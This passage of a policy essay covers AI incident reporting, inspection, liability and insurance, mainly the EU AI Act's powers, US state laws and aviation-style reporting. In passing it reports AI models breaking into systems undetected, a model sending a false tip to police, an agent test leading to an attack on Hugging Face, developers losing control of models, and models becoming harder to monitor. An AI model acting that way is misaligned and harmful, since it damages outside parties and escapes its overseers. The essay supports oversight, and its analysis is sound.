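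Michael's role could make companies more reluctant to report. Anthropic, which is still in court with the Pentagon, would be giving evidence of its models' failures to an official who has argued that the company can't be trusted. Whoever is right in that dispute, it would be better for developers to report to an office with no stake in buying or banning their models.

At a meeting in November, Michael reported on progress towards national standards for developers' incident reports. The members also discussed how operators of critical infrastructure could share information about weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to Ekonomist, a Turkish magazine relaying Reuters. The magazine says the Force's 120 days began with the October 15 meeting, so the Force's recommendations are due around February 12, 2027.

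#### The 2015 information-sharing law

Companies that share information already have some legal protection, though Congress has repeatedly let it lapse. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share signs of cyberattacks, and ways to defend against them, with one another and with the government, and shields them from some lawsuits for doing so. It also protects defensive monitoring that might otherwise break surveillance rules.

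The US cyber information-sharing law has lapsed twice and expires again on December 11, 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The House of Representatives has passed a defence bill that would extend the law through 2035 and add a definition of AI. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that 35 business associations support the extension, but the Senate's defence bill has been stalled since a vote to begin debate failed in July. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026).

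Renewal would help a power company warn others that somebody's AI agent had broken into its network. It would help much less with a warning that a model confuses transformers 14 and 41, because that isn't a cyber threat. A company worried about being sued over the second kind of warning would need a different protection.

### Voluntary and mandatory reporting

Voluntary reporting has worked better than a sceptic might have expected. OpenAI and Anthropic published details that embarrassed them, and they would probably have disclosed less on a form from a state emergency office. Companies may also share more about near misses if they know nobody will use the report against them.

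Developers that report incidents voluntarily choose what to look for, when to publish and what outsiders can examine. Ekonomist notes that developers' disclosures often came weeks or months late, and that some cases became public only after independent researchers uncovered them. The companies that report also don't necessarily have the most incidents. A developer that publishes nothing may have safer models, or may not have looked for incidents.

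If a mandatory system defines reportable incidents too broadly, the authority receives thousands of reports about minor faults such as duplicate emails and may overlook a serious one. If the definition is too narrow, as with California's threshold of death or injury for most categories, the authority learns of few incidents before someone is hurt. Lawyers may also limit compulsory reports to the minimum required. A US bill from July 2026, described in Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), would require AI companies to report incidents and faults to the government. How well it worked would depend largely on how officials defined a fault.

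American aviation uses both mandatory and voluntary reporting. Airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board of accidents and certain serious incidents. Pilots, mechanics and controllers can also report lesser problems confidentially to a system that NASA has run since 1976. If somebody reports an unintentional violation within 10 days, the Federal Aviation Administration will generally not penalise them for it, though this doesn't cover crimes or accidents. Pilots have less reason to fear NASA because it neither licenses nor fines them. The safety board investigates causes, and its reports can't be used as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

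Some members of Congress want a similar board for AI. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes a proposed National Cyber and AI Investigations Board, housed in CISA, that would study major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. It would have no power to regulate, and its findings would not expose anyone to liability. It would cover the attack on Hugging Face, but probably not a series of missed repairs unless they counted as a cyber incident.

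The aviation model suggests a reasonable way to divide AI incident reports. Developers and deployers would have to report any incident that harmed outsiders and inform the people harmed, while near misses would go to a confidential system with protection from penalties. This protection should cover the act of reporting but not the harm itself, so that a developer couldn't avoid paying for damage by reporting it.

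The comparison with aviation is limited because aviation authorities can usually tell easily that an accident has happened and whose aircraft was involved. An airliner has a registration number, a flight recorder and passengers who will report problems. The message to the Philadelphia police had none of these, and no reporting rule could have helped the police until Anthropic searched its own records.

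## Legal duties, contracts and outside inspection

After an incident, a company decides how much to disclose unless somebody can legally demand more. An inspector examining a power company's maintenance agent might want the agent's logs from last spring, a chance to test its model, or an order requiring the developer to fix a fault. Whether she can get any of these depends on where the power company operates, what it uses the agent for and what its contracts allow.

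| Power | Who holds it | Over whom | From | Used by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Records** | National authorities in the EU | Suppliers and deployers of high-risk systems | December 2027 or August 2028 | Not yet in force |
| **Information** | European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | Yes, in August and November |
| **Access to the model** | European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | No announced use |
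| **Correction and withdrawal** | European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | No announced use |
| **Withdrawal** | White House budget office (OMB) | US federal agencies | April 2026 | Unclear |
| **Payment of fines** | European Commission | Developers of general-purpose models | August 2026 | No announced fines |
| **Payment of damages** | Courts | Whoever is liable | Long-standing, with new EU rules from December 2026 | Depends on the country and the claim |

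### Records

The EU's AI Act has its most detailed rules on use for systems it classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, assesses benefit claims or acts as a safety component in the electricity supply. These rules were due to start in August 2026. Amendments passed that summer postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). From then on:

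- The supplier must build the system to log events automatically. Supplier and deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.
- The supplier must design the system so that a person can understand its limits, override it and stop it. The deployer must give that job to people with the right training and authority.
- The deployer must follow the supplier's instructions and watch how the system performs. If it appears dangerous, the deployer must suspend it and tell the supplier and the authorities. Employers must also tell staff before using such a system at work.
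- The supplier must keep collecting data on how the system performs in customers' hands, under a written plan. The Act calls this post-market monitoring.

Six months of the maintenance agent's calls would come to about 3.65 million records. Storing them would be cheap, but six months may be too short. One of the break-ins by Anthropic's models went unnoticed for six to eight months, and by then a company that kept its logs for only the minimum period might have deleted the evidence.

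The Act's duty on human oversight sets no minimum for how many mistakes the person must catch. A company could appoint a trained planner, give her a stop button and send her 200 requests a day, most of which she approves without much thought. But the Act requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", so an inspector could reasonably ask for evidence of how many planted errors she caught.

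The maintenance agent may fall outside these rules as a planning tool, but the power company could bring it within them by letting it decide when to disconnect a line. A deployer that gives a general-purpose system a new, high-risk purpose takes on all of the supplier's duties under the Act. Systems already in service when the rules begin are generally exempt until someone significantly changes their design, so a company may be tempted to put off an update that an old agent needs.

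Public bodies and some private companies must also assess how a high-risk system could affect people's fundamental rights before they deploy it, and send the results to the authorities. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that this duty begins on December 2, 2027, and that the Commission is taking comments on a draft form until January 15. A benefits office would have to fill in the form, but the Act exempts safety systems for electricity and other critical infrastructure.

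The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever operates it. If an army lent its AI agent to a civilian rescue service, the Act would cover that use.

OMB's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets AI rules for US federal agencies, except for national security systems. Rao and colleagues cite it as requiring agencies to monitor AI continuously. It does not directly bind a private power company.

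### Information

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models on the EU market have had to document them for the authorities and for companies that build on them. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2, 2025, according to EUbusiness. If the power company builds its own agent on a developer's model, it can ask the developer for information about the model's abilities and limits. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. They submit their safety frameworks and a report on each model through a secure European Commission platform.

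#### The Commission's first requests

The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on August 2, 2026, and sent its first requests for information later that month. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the requests to August 24. *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (Mondaq) dates them to August 29, which must be too late, because *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had reported them by August 26.

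Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Commission had sent questions about safety to about 10 developers of the most advanced models and questions about copyright to about 20 companies. TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Chinese companies among the recipients. The safety questions covered how developers protect their models, use outside evaluators and monitor models after release. According to Nemko Digital, a certification company, the Commission also asked what developers had done about the evaluators' recommendations.

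The requests were titled "Simple request for information", but the Act allows the Commission to fine a developer that doesn't answer or gives a misleading answer. The threat of a fine seems to have made a difference. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had earlier handed over documents voluntarily, which the AI Office judged insufficient. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* that every company replied to the formal requests. The Commission hasn't published the replies, so outsiders can't tell how much more they contain than the earlier documents.

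On November 6 the Commission again questioned OpenAI and Anthropic, asking how many incidents there had been, which affected Europe, which models caused them and what the companies had changed. Uuk reports that it also asked about claims that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Virkkunen explained that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, and that developers sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). Asking developers for information therefore can't uncover incidents they haven't looked for.

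The companies could also dispute whether the Act covers these incidents, a doubt raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and according to Constantin, lawyers say this means it does not cover tests. That argument is stronger for an unreleased model than for Claude Haiku 4.5, which was already on sale when it sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Virkkunen maintains that developers must always report incidents. If a developer refuses to answer on these grounds, a court may have to decide.

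#### American states and China

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required developers of the largest models, if their annual revenue exceeds $500 million, to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new model when they release it. They must also regularly send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. The law forbids materially false statements about these risks, so the attorney general can now enforce some promises that developers once made voluntarily. It does not require an outside audit.

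New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee them. An Illinois law, in force since January 2026, requires employers to tell workers when they use AI in decisions such as hiring, promotion and discipline, and bars them from using it in a way that has a discriminatory effect. If the maintenance agent decided which crews in Illinois got overtime, this law might apply, and a worker who was denied overtime could complain to the state.

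The US Federal Trade Commission can order companies to answer questions about their practices. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to explain how they test and monitor chatbots that act as companions. Virkkunen told ECO in November that several American states were also investigating AI incidents.

China intervenes earlier. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require a company to complete a security assessment and register its service before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. The assessment focuses heavily on what the model says, including about politics. The authorities had registered several hundred services by 2025, and they can also make a company explain its training data and algorithms. The measures don't cover agents that a company uses only internally, so the power company's agent would be exempt in China, however dangerous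 its work orders were. Under EU law, even an internal system can be high-risk.

### Access for outside inspectors

Documents tell an inspector what a developer believes about its model. To check whether the developer is right, she needs more.

| What inspectors need | Why they need it | What they get now |
|---|---|---|
| **Logs** | Tests can't show what an agent did last month | Mostly what the company chooses to share |
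| **Access to the model** | Inspectors need to test the version in service, with and without its safeguards | Government institutes get it by agreement; the Commission can demand it |
| **Staff** | Testing takes time and rare skills | Small teams |
| **Independence** | A company may avoid an evaluator who embarrasses it | Developers usually choose their private evaluators |

The Commission can require a developer to open its model for evaluation if documents leave questions unanswered, or if it suspects a serious risk. The developer may have to provide an ordinary connection to the service or, if necessary, access to the source code. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*, a regulation in force since August 10, 2026 sets out how developers must provide this access and how the Commission appoints independent experts.

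The European Commission also has a scientific panel that can warn it of risks. The Commission says the panel held a special meeting on October 9 about incidents in which developers lost control of models.

The AI Office had about 140 staff before its new powers began, of whom 40 worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. It has about ten leading developers to oversee, which leaves about four safety staff for each, and those staff also have other work. Virkkunen told TVN24 that models have become so advanced that evaluating them takes more expertise and time, and that the Commission had sent companies guidance on how to run outside evaluations. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

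American and British government institutes rely on agreements with developers to test their models. NIST (2026) says its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has memoranda with frontier developers that give it privileged access to models before and after release. The developers waive their terms of service so that the centre's staff can try to break through the models' safeguards. The centre shares its results with the companies in confidence. This confidentiality probably encourages developers to cooperate, but a power company deciding whether to keep using a model may never see the results. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests models before release, including GPT-6 Astra, and it too depends on developers' consent.

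Voluntary access can vary between companies. In May 2026, KFGO quoted a Commission spokesperson as saying that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a model, while talks with Anthropic had not reached that stage. The Commission could not then compel either company to provide access, but it has been able to since August.

#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that independent evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Hungary has since proposed a similar measure to other EU governments, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*.

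An embedded outside evaluator could spot problems in time to act on them. Such an evaluator might have objected when OpenAI's staff let the test behind the Hugging Face attack continue. By gathering records for METR, Anthropic has already found one incident it had missed.

Under a pledge, however, the company can still choose the evaluators, limit what they see and decide what they may publish. OpenAI, for example, limited the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack to one week. Evaluators would be more independent if they had a fixed term, access to records that the company couldn't revoke, and the right to report directly to a regulator.

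Most of these inspectors would examine the model but not the maintenance agent, so they wouldn't know that the power company had allowed the agent to close work orders without a technician's report. To catch that, the company would need its own auditor or a regulator with the authority to read its logs.

### Correction and withdrawal

If the Commission finds a serious risk in a general-purpose model, it can order the developer to reduce the risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. National authorities will have similar powers over most high-risk systems once the rules for those systems apply. According to Mondaq, the AI Office itself oversees systems whose developer also built the underlying model.

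The Commission has not announced any such order. According to Uuk, three civil-society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers urged EU leaders in November to follow up the requests for information with evaluations, removal from the market and fines where needed.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the strictest duties also apply to open-source models that pose the greatest risks, but a recall couldn't reach copies people had already downloaded.

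#### US agencies and waivers

Since April 2026, OMB's memorandum has required agencies to stop using high-impact AI that lacks minimum controls, including testing before use, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, human oversight and a way for people to appeal. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a control if applying it would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must report the waiver to OMB and publish a summary.

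Under this system, an official rules on controls for software that their own agency wants to use. Public summaries help only if they contain enough detail for readers to question the decision. The gaps in agencies' 2025 records on high-impact uses date from before the deadline, so they don't show how many agencies broke the rule. They do suggest that many still had a lot of work to do to comply.

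Agencies can demand more through contracts. OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, which covers most purchases begun since autumn 2025, bars suppliers from training commercial models on non-public government data without explicit consent. A July 2025 presidential order on political neutrality in language models requires contracts to make suppliers pay for removing a model if they break the neutrality terms and don't fix the breach.

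In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a standard clause that would let the government use a supplier's AI for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had refused to accept the same condition from the Pentagon. The clause would strengthen the government's position as a customer, but it wouldn't necessarily make AI systems safer, because it would also remove limits that a developer had set for safety reasons.

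#### The power company's contract

The power company can't fine its developer or order a recall, but it can negotiate. A useful contract would give it:

- copies of the agent's logs for two years;
- 60 days' notice before the developer retires or changes a model, enough for a 30-day trial and some repairs;
- the right to let its own auditor test the service;
- prompt warning of faults that other customers have found;
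- its prompts, test cases and records in a usable form when it leaves.

A large utility may get most of these, while a small one may have to accept standard terms. Small companies could get better terms by buying together. According to Mätzler, the AI Office has also opened a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. A European utility could therefore complain to the Commission if its developer withheld required documentation.

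### Fines, damages and insurance

The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a developer with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. California's limit is $1 million per violation. New York's will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The state fines would have little financial effect on a developer of that size, though it might fear the publicity.

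Fines also go to governments, not to the people harmed. The EU's newest ban lets those people complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of turnover. The ban, which has applied under the Act since December 2, 2026, covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

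#### Harm to people outside the contract

Suppose transformer 41 catches fire because the agent closed the wrong work order. The fire injures a passer-by, and the resulting power cut closes a bakery for a day. Neither victim has a contract with the developer. Each would probably sue the power company first and have to show that the company's carelessness caused the loss. They would need the logs to do that, and the company holds them.

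The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes this easier for some victims. It applies to products that go on the market after December 9, 2026, and treats software, including AI, as a product. The passer-by would have to prove that a defect in the product caused the injury, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court could order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and could presume a defect if technical complexity made it excessively difficult to prove one. But the developer might still blame the power company's instructions or permissions.

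The directive would not help the bakery, because it covers individuals and not businesses, and mainly covers injury, damage to private property and loss of personal data. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police could not have used it either, even if they had been in Europe. They would have needed other laws, such as those on negligence or computer intrusion. The Commission also proposed a separate directive to help victims of AI sue for negligence, but withdrew it in 2025.

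Since January 2026, California has barred a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, including that the company's conduct caused the loss.

Insurance pays only if the policy covers the harm, and liability insurance usually pays only if the policyholder is legally responsible. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. If the power company's policy contains one, the company may have to pay the passer-by itself. A cyber policy may not cover the harm either, because an agent that closes a work order with its own credentials hasn't broken into a computer system.

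Insurers also have to consider many claims arriving at once. If the same faulty model caused $10 million of damage at each of 50 utilities, the total would be $500 million, and an insurer that expected unrelated accidents might not have set aside enough. This gives insurers a reason to ask which model a customer uses, who can stop it and whether there is a backup. They could become useful inspectors, but only for customers who want or need cover, and the AI Act doesn't require anyone to buy it.

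### Binding rules or voluntary commitments

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed in September 2026, shows how extensive voluntary commitments can be on paper. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of checks. Companies monitor their models in training and in use, and make sure the models don't hack into systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, an outside auditor checks them again, and an independent board committee receives the results.

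The accord gives outsiders very little power to hold a company to its terms. Business Standard notes that it names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out standards among themselves. None of the four layers compensates victims. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." CNA reports that Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, will lead a working group on carrying out the accord, so the companies will at least have to discuss their progress with officials.

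Supporters of voluntary rules can point out that lawmakers are slow. In April 2026 the European Commission still described its thinking on how to regulate AI agents as "only preliminary", though many companies were already using them. The EU then postponed its high-risk rules by 16 months. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both favour industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. Developers know their models best, and they can quickly change a test if it stops working.

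This is a good argument against writing test methods into law. It is a weaker argument against a duty to keep logs or let inspectors in, because those duties will make sense whatever the next model can do. Developers also have commercial reasons to set themselves easy standards. Virkkunen told TVN24 that competition is now so intense that companies may release products they haven't tested enough. A careful developer that delays a release can lose customers to one that doesn't, and a rule that binds both reduces that risk.

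Another objection to binding rules is that companies will do the minimum and share less. Government institutes have gained access to unreleased models without any legal power, and a developer that feared a fine might show them less. This is a real drawback, though the Commission's experience suggests it can be modest. The voluntary documents were inadequate, and everyone replied to the formal requests.

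Binding rules can also go unchecked. The open letter described by Uuk criticizes the AI Act for resting its most demanding duties on developers' own declarations, such as their reported test results, and asks the EU to build the capacity to verify them. Without that capacity, the Act differs less from the accord than it seems to, because under both, officials mostly read companies' own accounts of themselves.

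Governments should legally require companies to keep records, search them and admit inspectors, because these are the duties a company with something to hide has most reason to neglect. They could leave the details of testing to standards that developers and outside experts revise together. An inspector who can read the maintenance agent's logs can look up how often it has confused transformers 14 and 41, so the law doesn't need to specify the right test for that mistake.
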